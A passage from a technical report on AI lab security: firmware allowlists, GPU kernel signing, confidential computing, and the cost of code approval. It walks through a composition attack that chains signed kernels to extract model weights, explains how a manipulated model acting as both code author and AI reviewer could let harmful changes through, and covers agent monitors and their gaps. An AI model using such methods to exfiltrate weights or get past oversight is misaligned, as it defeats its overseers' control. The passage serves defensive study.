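A fleet of 10,000 servers with 20 firmware components each has 200,000 values to check. The allowlist is much shorter, because identical servers should run identical firmware. If the lab has four server models and accepts two versions of each component during an update, it needs only 160 reference values. The lab still has to obtain each one from the manufacturer or measure it on a machine it has reason to trust.

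Keeping the servers matched to the list is harder. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware in a large AI data centre fails daily and sometimes hourly, and Eclypsium warns that new equipment almost always arrives with old firmware. A technician who replaces a failed network card may therefore cause a mismatch. If 0.01% of the values are wrong on a given day, the verifier will report 20 mismatches. Most will be harmless, and staff who get used to dismissing them may also dismiss one caused by a real attack.

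A lab can reduce the noise by updating and measuring spare parts before they reach the racks, and by linking each mismatch to a repair record. If a technician recently replaced a card, that probably explains the mismatch, but the server should still stay in quarantine until the card has the right firmware. The lab should investigate any mismatch on a server that nobody has touched.

Firmware updates cause little downtime. If each server needs two half-hour updates a year, a fleet of 10,000 servers loses 10,000 server-hours, or about 0.01% of its annual total. Timing is a bigger problem, because restarting one server can interrupt a training job that spans a thousand. Engineers will therefore want to wait for a break between jobs. They also have to wait for suppliers. AMI sent its fix for the 2025 flaw to the server manufacturers, which had to add it to their own updates before customers could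 install it.

### Withdrawing old firmware

Like other signed software, old firmware with a known flaw usually keeps its valid signature, so an attacker may be able to reinstall it. In September 2025, Ivanov reported that one Supermicro motherboard allowed such downgrades. A January 2026 update blocked them because its new checks rejected the old files' layout, but Supermicro kept using the same signing key. Ivanov recommended replacing the key.

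Each way of withdrawing old firmware has a drawback:

- Forbidden lists, such as Secure Boot's dbx, block known bad digests, but they work only if every machine gets the current list. Matrosov and Pagani found that the copy on the UEFI Forum's website had lacked some of the entries in Microsoft's copy for more than six months.
- Minimum version numbers, which some chips store in fuses, block every older release at once. The change is permanent, so if the new firmware turns out to have a serious fault, the lab can't go back.
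- Replacing the signing key invalidates everything signed with the old one. The device needs a way to accept the new key, and the fused digest in Boot Guard doesn't allow this. Attackers who published data from the manufacturer MSI in 2023 exposed four Boot Guard keys that affected 116 products, and owners can't fix those machines with an ordinary update.
- Removing the old digest from the verifier's reference values is easy to reverse and doesn't stop any server from starting. It only stops the server from receiving work and keys, and it depends on the device being able to attest.

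The last option is the safest to start with. When a fix arrives, the lab can add its digest to the list and install it on a small group of servers, then on the rest. At 500 servers a day, a fleet of 10,000 would take 20 days, during which the verifier has to accept both versions. The lab can then remove the old digest. Servers that missed the update go into quarantine, where administrators can still reach and repair them.

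The lab should raise the minimum version number in the hardware only after that. Before it does, engineers should update the spare parts in storage and the backup firmware that many servers keep for emergencies. If the backup is older than the new minimum, a failed update could leave the server unable to start. For an urgent flaw, the lab could remove the old digest immediately and accept that much of the fleet will stop working until it has the fix.

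Machines with an exposed key that the lab can't replace are a harder case. An attacker with that key can pass the first check of the boot process and may then be able to falsify the later measurements. The lab could use such machines for jobs without valuable weights, but it shouldn't release keys to them based on a quote.

### What would show that a fleet is under control

A lab that claims to control its firmware should be able to say what share of its components provide signed measurements, what share report only a version number, and what share report nothing. If 14 of the 20 components in each server provide signed measurements, the lab has to trust 60,000 of the 200,000 values without signed evidence. The lab should also publish how long it took to remove the last copy of the vulnerable firmware after its most recent serious flaw, including copies on spare parts and on servers that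 were out of service at the time.

Tests would be more convincing than an inventory. Security staff could install an old but validly signed BMC firmware version on ten servers without warning the operators, and put altered firmware on a few isolated test machines. The verifier should quarantine all of these machines before they receive work or keys. If an old version passes, the lab has failed to withdraw it, even if its records list it as withdrawn.

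The lab also needs evidence that doesn't come from the servers' own reports. Technicians could remove random servers, read the firmware directly from the memory chips with separate equipment, and compare it with the digests those servers had attested. If they examine 300 servers and find no differences, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the fleet has altered firmware in those chips. This is good evidence against a fault that affects many machines, such as a bad shipment from a supplier. But an attacker may need only one server, and a sample of 300 from 10,000 has a 3% chance of including it.

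## Can enforcement reach the code on the accelerator?

A node can pass every check described so far and still run GPU code that nobody approved, because Linux treats GPU kernels as data and the GPU runs whatever the driver sends it. An intruder who controls an approved Python process can write a new GPU kernel as text, compile it in memory with libraries already on the node, and launch it.

Checking the code that runs on the accelerator matters because the weights are in GPU memory, usually unencrypted, for as long as a job runs. A rogue GPU kernel could copy them into a buffer that the job sends over the network, or alter a few of them at every training step. Software on the host can check GPU kernels with today's hardware, but an intruder with root access can switch that software off. An accelerator that checked signatures itself could still reject code without a valid signature.

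### How a GPU kernel reaches the GPU

Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), in *WarpGuard*, describe how this works on Nvidia's GPUs. Most of them work at Nvidia.

1. Compile. A compiler turns the developer's code, typically C++, into PTX, an intermediate language that isn't tied to one GPU model.
2. Translate. A second compiler turns the PTX into SASS, the GPU's native instructions. Developers can do this in advance, or the driver can do it when a program launches the GPU kernel.
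3. Package. The developer's tools bundle the compiled versions inside the host program's file.
4. Launch. The host program names a GPU kernel, sets the number of threads and passes arguments, such as the memory addresses of the data.
5. Load. Nvidia's runtime software picks the right version and copies it into GPU memory, and the driver tells the GPU to start.

The runtime doesn't check that the GPU kernel is the one the developer intended. If the GPU kernel came inside an approved program, that program's digest covers it on disk. But once the program starts, the GPU kernel is in ordinary memory, where an intruder can alter it before the runtime copies it to the GPU.

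GPU memory has a similar weakness. A CPU can mark areas of memory as data only and refuse to execute them. According to Lindenmeier and colleagues, Nvidia's GPUs have no such marking, so a GPU can execute anything a program has written into its memory. A signature check at load time would therefore miss code that an attacker changed or added afterwards.

The translation step also makes it harder to decide what to sign. A lab that signs PTX needs only one signature for many GPU models, but it has to trust the driver's compiler, because the GPU runs the compiler's output rather than the code the lab signed. A signature on SASS covers the exact instructions the GPU runs, but the lab would have to sign again for each GPU generation and whenever a compiler update changes the SASS. *WARPGUARD* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), a separate project with almost the same name, argues that security checks belong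 at the SASS level because that is the only place to see which function calls survive compilation.

Signing SASS also rules out compiling GPU kernels on the node, as torch.compile and Triton normally do, unless the node can get a signature for each compiled kernel. The signed compiler caches described earlier would avoid this problem for code that the lab can compile in advance.

### What the SL5 draft asks for

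NIST's control SI-7(15), called Code Authentication, requires an organisation to authenticate software or firmware "prior to installation" and lets it choose which components to cover. Thiergart and colleagues apply the control to all code that runs on accelerators in a Weight Enclave, including operator binaries, which are the compiled code for single operations such as multiplying two matrices. They also require the accelerator itself to verify the code's signature before executing it.

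The change in timing closes a large gap. Under NIST's wording, a lab could comply by checking a container's signature at installation, even if an intruder launched a new GPU kernel an hour later. An accelerator that followed the SL5 draft would not run that kernel.

For firmware, the draft requires accelerators to accept only code that the manufacturer has signed, even if an attacker fully controls the host. Accelerators must verify the signature with keys embedded during manufacturing. This rule makes a lab dependent on the manufacturer's signing key, a dependence of the kind that hurt Bit9's customers. It also prevents the lab from fixing a firmware flaw itself.

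The accelerator must also be able to block the host from accessing its memory and keep its encryption keys where the host can't read them. Data arrives encrypted, and only the accelerator decrypts it. Together, these requirements should protect the weights even if an intruder has root access to the host. Labs must verify attestation continuously and keep logs that reveal tampering.

Commercial accelerators didn't meet these requirements when the draft appeared in March 2026, and the draft lists whether suitable ones will arrive in time as an open question. It advises labs to approach manufacturers while a chip's architecture is still under discussion, because such features take years to develop.

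### What Nvidia's confidential computing covers

Confidential computing is the closest thing on the market. It usually relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), which RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* describes as an isolated environment that protects data and code even if an attacker has compromised the operating system.

In Nvidia's version, the customer's program and the GPU driver run inside a confidential virtual machine, which the main processor isolates from the rest of the server. The virtual machine can check the GPU's attestation before sending it any data, and encryption protects the data in transit. A cloud provider's administrator who controls the rest of the server shouldn't be able to read the weights.

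The GPU's report identifies the device and its firmware, but not the GPU kernels that will run. Software in the virtual machine chooses those kernels. Thiergart and colleagues note that even on Blackwell, the generation after the H100's, memory isolation and code verification depend on the main processor's TEE. They add that commercial threat models exclude physical attacks. If an intruder gets into the virtual machine through a flaw in the serving software, the GPU will run the intruder's kernels, because the requests come from a trusted virtual machine.

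Customers also have to combine evidence from two manufacturers. *OpenPcc* (2026) presents an open-source model-serving system that checks the processor and the GPU together and keeps a verifiable log of the software. Its developers tested it with Llama-3 8B, a small language model, on an Intel processor and an Nvidia H100. Their additions used a single-digit percentage of the GPU's computing time per request, in addition to any overhead from the hardware protection.

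NVIDIA reports "minimal performance overheads" for confidential computing on Blackwell, based on tests with the language model Qwen 3.5 at various loads and text lengths. NVIDIA was testing its own product, and the tests covered only inference. *Challenging the Boundaries of CC*, by the security company CENSUS, reports that cloud deployments concentrate trust in the vendors, and that in confidential mode customers couldn't use NVIDIA's feature for dividing one GPU among several jobs.

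A lab can already use these products to partly control GPU code. It could compile every GPU kernel in advance, put the results in a signed virtual-machine image and turn off translation by the driver. A key server could then release the key to the weights only if the processor and the GPU both passed attestation. This would keep unapproved GPU kernels out of the image, but it wouldn't stop an intruder who took over the running program. Anthropic's proposed loader, described earlier, would be stricter because it would be separate from the rest of the server software and accept only signed programs.

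### Approved operations in a harmful order

An accelerator that checked every signature could still leak the weights. In a composition attack, an intruder combines operations that are harmless on their own. Suppose a lab has signed three GPU kernels that a language model needs:

- Index picks rows from a table. Normally it looks up the list of numbers that represents each word.
- Copy moves a block of data from one part of GPU memory to another.
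- Send passes the contents of the answer buffer to the host.

An intruder who controls the host can choose the order of these operations and the memory addresses they use. The intruder gives Index the address of a weight matrix in place of its table and has it select the first 1,024 rows. Copy moves those rows to the answer buffer, and Send delivers them. If the matrix has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns of 16-bit weights, each round extracts 16 MiB, and after eight rounds the intruder has the whole matrix. All 24 launches pass the signature check, because the signatures cover the instructions in each GPU kernel but not the addresses or the order.

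The SL5 draft's hardware cap on outgoing data still helps here, because at 1 Mbit/s this one matrix would take about 18 minutes to leave the enclave. But the cap wouldn't stop an intruder from using the same trick to overwrite weights.

Thiergart and colleagues suggest two ways to prevent composition attacks. The accelerator's firmware could check that operations run in an approved sequence, or the lab could allow only fused GPU kernels, each combining many operations, after verifying that they don't leak data alone or in combination.

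### Checking the whole sequence

For approved sequences, the SL5 draft points to Ascend-CC, a 2024 research design for Huawei's Ascend chips that doesn't trust the host's processor at all. Dhar, Thorens and colleagues, in *GUARDAIN*, describe a closely related system, from the same lead author, that also handles training. They built it by modifying the firmware and software of the Ascend 910A, a neural processing unit (NPU), which is a chip specialised for AI. A job runs as follows:

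1. The model's owner encrypts the weights and the operator binaries. The owner also computes an authentication code, a digest that depends on a secret key, for each binary and for the whole sequence.
2. The host copies the encrypted model to the chip and writes a list of tasks.
3. When the host gives the command to start, the chip's firmware cuts off the host's access to the model, the data and the task list.
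4. The firmware compares the task list with the approved sequence and checks each binary. If the host has added a copy command or swapped two operators, the job stops.
5. The chip decrypts the weights and runs the tasks.
6. The chip encrypts the result before it lets the host read it.

Locking the memory before the check is essential. Otherwise the host could present a correct task list, wait for approval and then change it.

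The authentication codes cover which operators run and in what order, but not the memory addresses, which also mattered in the example above. For the addresses, Dhar and colleagues rely on a separate rule that stops the host from placing the output in memory already in use. A lab facing a well-funded attacker would probably want the approval to cover the arguments of every task as well.

For Llama models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, the protection generally added less than 0.1% to inference time. It added 0.16% to the training time of a language model with 162 million parameters. Loading a model with 125 million parameters took 50% to 71% longer, but a server loads a model once and then uses it many times.

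These figures come from single chips, whereas a frontier training run uses thousands that constantly exchange data. Dhar and colleagues say that most ways of splitting a model across chips would need significant design changes, including dedicated hardware to encrypt the traffic. The link between two chips can carry 60 gigabytes a second. The fastest encryption they measured on the chip's own processor cores was 6.1 gigabytes a second, about a tenth of the link's capacity, and it dropped to about 1.6 on larger blocks of data. GUARDAIN also allows only one user per chip, and an attacker can still see the model's structure.

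The design also requires developers to compile the whole training calculation in advance, including the steps that compute errors and update the weights. The firmware blocks memory inspection and performance profiling because an intruder could use them to read the weights, but engineers rely on these tools to diagnose crashes and slowdowns. A lab couldn't add the check to its existing accelerators on its own, because the check needs new firmware signed by the manufacturer.

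*SecNPU*, a later design for inference, also makes the chip's protection independent of the host's processor. Its results come from a simulator, so the design still needs testing on a physical chip.

### Fusing operations into one GPU kernel

As described earlier, torch.compile already combines some of a model's operations for speed. For security, a lab could combine all the operations needed to produce the next token. The host could then start the calculation but couldn't insert a copy command in the middle.

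Thiergart and colleagues see an advantage in not needing the manufacturer's help, though they expect the lab's work to be more complicated. That advantage applies only to composition attacks, because the accelerator would still have to check the signature on the fused GPU kernel. The lab's engineers would have to write and tune a large program for each model design and GPU generation, and somebody would have to verify the program again after every change.

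Verification may be the hardest part. Every answer depends on the weights, so a verifier can't forbid all data flow from the weights to the output. It has to distinguish normal answers from outputs that conceal a copy of the weights.

Honeycomb, a 2023 research system for AMD's GPUs, solves an easier problem. It loads a GPU program only if analysis first shows that the program will stay within its permitted areas of memory. Dhar and colleagues list it in their comparison of earlier systems as still relying on AMD's protection for the main processor. Such an analysis could show that a fused GPU kernel never reads another job's data, but not that the job's own output is safe, because the kernel needs permission to read the weights.

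Fusion looks most practical for a finished model that serves customers, since the same calculation runs millions of times. Verified sequences probably suit training better, because a training step has too many operations to fuse but repeats them in much the same order. Neither method suits interpretability research well, because researchers want to stop a model partway and examine whatever looks interesting. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether either method is feasible for training, inference, fine-tuning or interpretability.

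### When an approved GPU kernel has a flaw

GPU kernels can contain memory bugs, like other software. If a GPU kernel writes past the end of a buffer, a malicious input may overwrite a function's return address, and execution then continues wherever the attacker chose. The GPU kernel's signature is still valid because the file hasn't changed.

SAGE, a 2023 research system, used a protected area of the host's processor to confirm that a GPU kernel was unmodified, but only before the kernel started. Two 2026 projects, both called WarpGuard, instead track what a kernel does while it runs.

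Lindenmeier and colleagues first map every jump that the host program and its GPU kernels should be able to make. During a run, their tool records the path each GPU kernel takes, and a separate verifier compares that path with the map. Recording every thread would produce far too much data. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32, called warps. The active threads in a warp execute the same instruction together, so one record per warp is usually enough.

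The tool also records where in the host program each launch came from, which GPU kernel the program launched and how many threads it requested. A verifier could use these records to detect an approved GPU kernel launched from the wrong place, a problem close to a composition attack. In the prototype, a person has to read the records and spot the mistake. The prototype identifies GPU kernels with FNV-1a, a fast 64-bit fingerprint not designed to resist deliberate forgery, so a production system would need a cryptographic digest.

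The tool detected a published attack of this kind when the testers reproduced it on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small Nvidia computer for robots and similar devices. Eight inference workloads ran 1.9 to 6.9 times slower when the tool recorded only which functions ran, and 15.5 to 120 times slower when it recorded every small block of instructions. The researchers call the overhead moderate for safety-critical devices, but even the smallest slowdown would nearly double the length of a training run. Their method also doesn't cover GPU kernels compiled during the run, which many PyTorch jobs use.

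Santos-Grueiro's tool can stop attacks as well as detect them. Before a protected function returns, the tool compares the return address with an authenticated record of the correct one. It also checks jumps whose destination is computed at run time, and halts the GPU kernel if the destination isn't permitted. In the tests, it stopped every attack that reached a protected point. It leaves a jump unprotected when it can't determine which destinations are legitimate.

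With these checks, longer workloads took about nine to ten times as long. Most of the delay came from the tool that inserts the checks during the run, while the main parts of the checking itself each added less than 1.3%. Santos-Grueiro also tried patching the checks into the GPU code in advance, which removed the large delay in two short tests. But only 17 of the 59 compiled GPU programs he examined had any places that met the patching method's requirements.

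Both projects trust the host's operating system and GPU driver, so they don't protect the weights from an intruder with root access. They are designed to catch malicious inputs that exploit a flawed GPU kernel. The table compares them with the checks in the SL5 draft.

| Attack | Signature check by the accelerator | Verified task sequence | Recording each GPU kernel's path | Checking jumps before they happen |
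|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altering a GPU kernel before it loads | Blocks it | Blocks it | Reports it | No protection |
| Launching a different approved GPU kernel | No protection | Blocks it | Records it for a person to review | No protection |
| Hijacking a flawed GPU kernel with a malicious input | No protection | No protection | Reports it | Blocks it at protected points |
| Launching unsigned GPU code with root access to the host | Blocks it | Blocks it | No protection | No protection |

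### A training run with enforced signatures

Nobody appears to have published a full training run on accelerators that enforce signatures themselves. How much enforcement would slow such a run depends heavily on when the accelerator checks signatures. If a training step takes two seconds and launches 5,000 GPU kernels, a 100-microsecond check at every launch would add half a second to each step, or 25%. Checking each kernel once, when it loads, would add almost no time over a long run. But one check is enough only if nobody can change the code afterwards, and that requires the memory protection that Nvidia's GPUs lack. Lindenmeier and colleagues recommend adding it to future hardware.

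Small differences in slowdown would matter to a lab. Each 1% adds more than 14 hours to a 60-day run, or about 144,000 accelerator-hours on a cluster of 10,000 accelerators.

A convincing test would train a mid-sized model from start to finish on several hundred accelerators, and repeat the run without enforcement for comparison. It should include restarts, failed hardware and at least one change to the model's code during the run, because a system that works only when nothing changes would be of little use in training. The lab should publish the slowdown, the number of GPU kernels it had to sign and each time engineers turned the check off.

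Meanwhile, testers with root access to the hosts would try to launch an unsigned GPU kernel, change a signed one after it had loaded, and use signed operations to extract a marked block of weights. If all three attempts failed and the run was only a few percent slower, manufacturers would have little reason left to call the SL5 rule impractical. If the testers extracted the marked block, a lab could still use signatures to keep out unapproved GPU code but would have to rely on the egress limit to protect the weights.

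## Can approval keep pace with research?

Signing scripts, compiler caches and GPU kernels protects a cluster only if a person or system approves the code before it runs. Critics of default-deny argue that researchers change their code too often for this to work. They expect researchers to wait, complain and eventually obtain exceptions so broad that the allowlist hardly restricts them. Supporters answer that a build service can check and sign most changes automatically, as Google's does for Borg, so approval takes almost no time or effort.

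The dispute is mostly about how much code a person has to read. Automatic checks take seconds or minutes, and a lab can buy more machines to run them, but it can't easily hire more people who understand its training code.

### 5,000 approvals a day

Suppose a lab has 500 researchers, and each launches 10 changed jobs a day. If a person has to spend 10 minutes approving each job, the 5,000 jobs require 833 hours of review a day. That is full-time work for about 104 reviewers, or roughly one for every five researchers.

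Even if a review takes 10 minutes on average, researchers would often wait much longer, because requests queue. Suppose one reviewer serves a team, requests arrive at random, and some reviews take far longer than others. Standard queueing theory gives an average wait before review of about 10 minutes if the reviewer is busy half the time, and about 90 minutes if busy 90% of the time. A lab can shorten the queue by pooling reviewers across teams, but those reviewers will know less about the code they approve.

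The lab can instead reserve human review for the base image, the shared libraries and jobs that access protected weights. Suppose engineers change the base image once a day and the shared libraries 20 times a day. If each base image change takes four hours to review and each library change takes half an hour, these reviews take 14 hours a day. Job reviews add to that total, depending on how many of the 5,000 jobs access protected weights.

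| Jobs that touch protected weights | Human review per day, in total | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| 5% (250 jobs) | 56 hours | 7 |
| 20% (1,000 jobs) | 181 hours | 23 |
| 50% (2,500 jobs) | 431 hours | 54 |

The remaining jobs still go through the build service and run in confinement, but nobody reads them first. A lab that mostly tests ideas on small models would be near the top of the table, where approval is manageable. A lab whose researchers spend most of their time fine-tuning or examining the newest model would be near the bottom, and the critics would have a strong case.

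Individual researchers also work more slowly on protected weights. The SL5 draft bans interactive coding inside Weight Enclaves, so a researcher can't test ideas there in a notebook. Suppose she would normally try 40 small variations in an afternoon. If each one needs five minutes of automatic building, testing and signing, she loses more than three hours. If each also waits 90 minutes for a reviewer, she will finish four or five in a day unless she submits several at once. The lab could approve an analysis tool once and let her choose the layer or prompt as a setting, but reviewers would have to check that no combination of settings can copy the weights out.

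AI agents could launch far more jobs than the researchers do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* reports that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. If 30,000 agents each launched one changed job a day, human review would take 5,000 hours a day, or 625 reviewers. If only 5% of the jobs touched protected weights, the lab would need about 33 reviewers, including those who review the image and libraries. Thiergart and colleagues give a lab approaching fully automated AI research as a primary use case for their draft, so they have to plan for this many jobs.

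### Human review at a company that doubled its output

Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. In the second quarter, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic cautions that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity, but reviewers still have to read those lines. The company describes human code review as a new bottleneck.

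Competition makes waiting for approval harder to accept. In November, the non-profit evaluator METR concluded that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). A lab moving that fast loses more progress with each day of delay, so its researchers have a stronger reason to ask for exceptions.

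*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) tracks what reviewers did under this kind of pressure at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of doubling the number of pull requests that each engineer merged. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, which colleagues can review before it is merged. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

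In a study by He and colleagues, the average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate the effect of AI use, they compared each developer's monthly pull requests before and after that person started using AI tools, relative to coworkers whose use didn't change in the same months. Their main estimate is an increase of about 46%, which is smaller than the overall rise because it leaves out changes that affected the whole company.

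Total review volume grew to 3.1 times its earlier level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | By the end of the study |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| An automated AI review | About 19% | About 84% |
| A human review with a written comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| A human approval without comment | About 50% | About 50% |

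The median reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those reviewers may have read the code carefully, but an admission controller can't distinguish a careful approval from a quick click. If this company had required human approval for all code on a cluster, the controller would have rejected about a third of the changes at the end of the study and admitted roughly half on an approval without comment.

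Supporters of automation can point out that the code didn't visibly get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He et al. warn that these measures miss many defects and maintenance problems. They are even weaker evidence about security, because engineers undo a change when they notice a problem, and attackers try to hide their backdoors.

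The company also had unlimited AI budgets and many new code repositories, so other companies may see a smaller change. He and colleagues advise companies to decide in advance which changes can be merged without human review. An AI lab could base that decision on access to protected weights, as in the calculation above.

People also tire of approving things one at a time. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks users to approve each action. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users turned on automatic approval for all actions in about 20% of sessions, and users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they were still paying attention. But an interruption comes too late if a program has already sent out an encryption key. A lab doesn't have to offer its researchers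 automatic approval, but it should expect them to want it.

### Can an AI reviewer approve the code?

Some companies want to remove people from code review. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) quotes an instruction that the software company StrongDM gives its agents: "Code must not be reviewed by humans." Some others in the debate want a person to remain responsible for every merge, while others want people to review only selected concerns.

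At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer reads proposed changes before they merge. The company studied past incidents on claude.ai, its chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind them. This is useful because the engineers who wrote the code had missed those bugs. But the AI reviewer would have missed the rest, and the analysis did not cover code written to deceive a reviewer.

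Replacing the human reviewer with a model is particularly risky if the same model also writes the code. Suppose a faulty or manipulated model writes 100 harmful changes, and the reviewer normally catches 90% of them. If the author and the reviewer have no weakness in common, 10 get through. Now suppose that 20 of the changes exploit a weakness that both share, such as susceptibility to misleading code comments. The reviewer misses all 20, along with 8 of the other 80, so 28 get through. A second review by the same model would reduce this only to about 21, even if the two reviews made independent mistakes on the other 80.

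A person or a different model would make a better second reviewer, though a different model may share some of the author's weaknesses, since developers train many models on the same public code. The lab also has to keep the reviewer's account and instructions out of the author's reach, so that an agent can't approve its own work.

Automated checks can handle the volume. According to Mint, an online monitor at Anthropic checks every action by the company's agents before it runs, usually within seconds. In August the monitor analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. At 10 minutes per decision, human approval would have taken about 167 million hours. A separate system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the most serious cases reach a person.

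These figures don't include how many of the blocks were mistaken or how many harmful actions got through. Also, a monitor that blocks only what it recognises as dangerous works more like antivirus software than an allowlist. A lab could reasonably let AI reviewers approve confined experiments, where a mistake does limited damage, and still require a person to approve code that runs near protected weights.

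### One refusal can stop 10,000 nodes

A fast approval system can still waste a lot of time if it refuses harmless code. Suppose a training job starts on 10,000 nodes, and each node makes 2,000 checks as it loads programs, libraries and scripts, for a total of 20 million checks. If the system wrongly refuses one in ten million, the lab should expect two wrongful refusals per launch. In a synchronised job, the nodes wait for one another at each training step, so one node that can't start can halt the whole job.

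If the errors were independent, about 86% of launches would have at least one. To reduce that to 1%, the lab would need an error rate of about one in two billion. Keeping spare nodes ready would be easier. With ten spares, the scheduler could replace the affected nodes in almost every launch.

But real errors are correlated, because identical nodes check identical files against the same policy. An average of two refusals per launch might mean that 4,999 launches have no refusals and then all 10,000 nodes refuse the same library in the next one. Spare nodes won't help, since they have the same bad policy, but the lab could have found the mistake by testing the new policy on a single node.

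Anthropic describes a failure that spread in a similar way, though its account doesn't mention an allowlist. A routine upgrade began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs because of one obscure debugging setting. Claude found the setting in about two hours by testing one at a time, work that Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. If a bad allowlist rule kept 10,000 nodes idle, the lab would lose 20,000 node-hours in two hours and 480,000 in two days.

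Refusals also disrupt some programs more than others. An agent whose action is blocked can often try something else, so one block in 47,000 may hardly slow it down. But at that rate, the job above would be refused more than 400 times every time it started.

### Rolling out a policy without stopping the fleet

Some of the available figures on friction come from laptops. sysdesign-wiki's *Rolling Out Santa Without Freezing Productivity* (2026), an unofficial summary, describes how the design-software company Figma introduced Santa. Figma first ran it in Monitor mode to learn which programs people used, then extended it to every company laptop over about three months. It ended up with about 150 company-wide rules and about 80,000 more that it generated automatically from software packages.

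After Figma's rollout, 95% of users had no more than three or four blocks a week, and users resolved more than 90% of all blocks themselves. Figma also made approvals reach a laptop within seconds instead of at the next regular update, which came every 60 seconds. If 500 researchers each had four blocks a week and resolved 90% of them alone, security staff would handle the other 200, which one person could do at 10 minutes each. That is far less work than reviewing every job, but only because users approve most of the blocked programs themselves.

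Figma used the data it had collected to order its rollout, starting with the 10% of users who had run no unknown programs in the previous month, then adding those who had run fewer than ten. Engineers and data scientists came last, as part of the final 30%. According to sysdesign-wiki, their tools, such as the Python distribution Anaconda, produce files that differ on every machine, so a rule broad enough to allow them would have allowed too much elsewhere. Google also had to make separate arrangements for its programmers. Such users would make up much of the staff at an AI lab, so Figma's low average may not carry over.

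A GPU fleet needs a different kind of staged rollout because one job can span hundreds of nodes. If engineers install a faulty policy on a random 1% of nodes, a job on 512 nodes has a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. Even this small rollout could therefore stop almost every large job.

Engineers should first try a new policy on a block of nodes that the scheduler keeps separate from the rest. They can run it there in audit mode while the old policy remains in force, then enforce it on a complete test job before extending it to other blocks. Jobs already running should normally keep the old policy until they finish or restart, so that the update doesn't interrupt them.

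Each node should also keep the previous policy so that engineers can restore it quickly if the new one fails. Engineers should limit rollback to one recent, signed version. Otherwise an intruder could deliberately cause a fault and restore a much older policy that still allows vulnerable software.

### Exceptions, overrides and urgent patches

Figma gave every user an official command, `/santa disable`, to bypass the allowlist. sysdesign-wiki argues that without one, people either wait for help or find workarounds that the security team can't see. When people use the command, the team learns which groups need better rules. This is a sensible compromise for laptops, but on a cluster, an intruder with a researcher's account could use a similar command.

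On nodes that hold protected weights, an emergency override should cover a single job and expire within hours. It should need approval from two people, which Thiergart and colleagues already require for critical operations that involve protected models. The egress limit should stay in force during the override, so that unreviewed code can run but can't send the weights out quickly. The lab needs to test the override with its normal approval server switched off, since engineers may need it during such an outage.

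Ordinary exceptions cause trouble more slowly. If a lab grants 20 a week and never removes any, it will have 1,040 after a year. If each expires after 30 days, about 86 will be active at once. But if staff renew half of the expiring exceptions each time, the number settles at about twice that. Staff should therefore have to justify each renewal, and repeated renewals usually mean that the lab needs a better rule.

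The number of exceptions can be misleading because some are much broader than others. Twenty exceptions for individual files may matter less than one that lets every program in researchers' home folders run. Before granting a broad exception, the lab could move the job to a confined node without protected weights, where the job might not need the exception.

Urgent patches also need fast approval, because delays leave known flaws unpatched. AI has increased the number of flaws that defenders have to fix. Anthropic reports that its model Claude Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand high-severity and critical vulnerabilities in important software during the first weeks of the company's Project Glasswing. Anthropic concludes that the bottleneck in cyber defence has shifted from finding vulnerabilities to patching them quickly enough.

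A lab can prepare an emergency route for patches in advance. A patch on this route could skip the usual waiting period and go to the front of the review queue, but the build service should still check its source and sign it. Engineers could test it on one block of nodes for an hour instead of several days. Until the patch is ready, they may be able to switch off the vulnerable feature or block network access to it. Once the new version is running, they also have to remove the old one from the allowlist.

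### Four measures that would settle the dispute

A lab could find out who is right by publishing the figures in this table over several months of normal research.

| Measure | How to count it | What the critics expect | What the supporters expect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval delay | Time from a request to permission to run, for the median job and the slowest 5%, including nights and weekends | Hours for ordinary changes | Minutes for most changes |
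| Exception rate | New and renewed exceptions per 1,000 jobs, with their scope and duration | Steady growth and routine renewals | A fall after the first few months |
| Share of compute under enforcement | GPU-hours on nodes that block violations, with a separate figure for nodes that hold protected weights | Large exemptions, even near the weights | Nearly full coverage near the weights |
| Blocked attacks | Share of attempts by the lab's own testers that the controls stop, including attempts through exceptions | Testers get in through the exceptions | Few attempts succeed |

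The lab would have to publish all four together, because it can improve one by worsening another. If reviewers approve everything immediately, the delay disappears but the testers get in. Broad exceptions could also shorten the delay, but they would leave much of the cluster exempt. A high share of compute under enforcement can be misleading too, since a lab might cover 95% of its GPU-hours and keep copies of its best model on the other 5%.

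It would also help to choose at random which research teams adopt enforcement first. A study by He and colleagues had to rely on developers who chose when to start using AI, which left the exact size of AI's effect uncertain. If a lab randomly split 20 similar teams into early and late adopters, it could compare how many planned experiments each group finished in three months and how many of the testers' attacks on each group succeeded.
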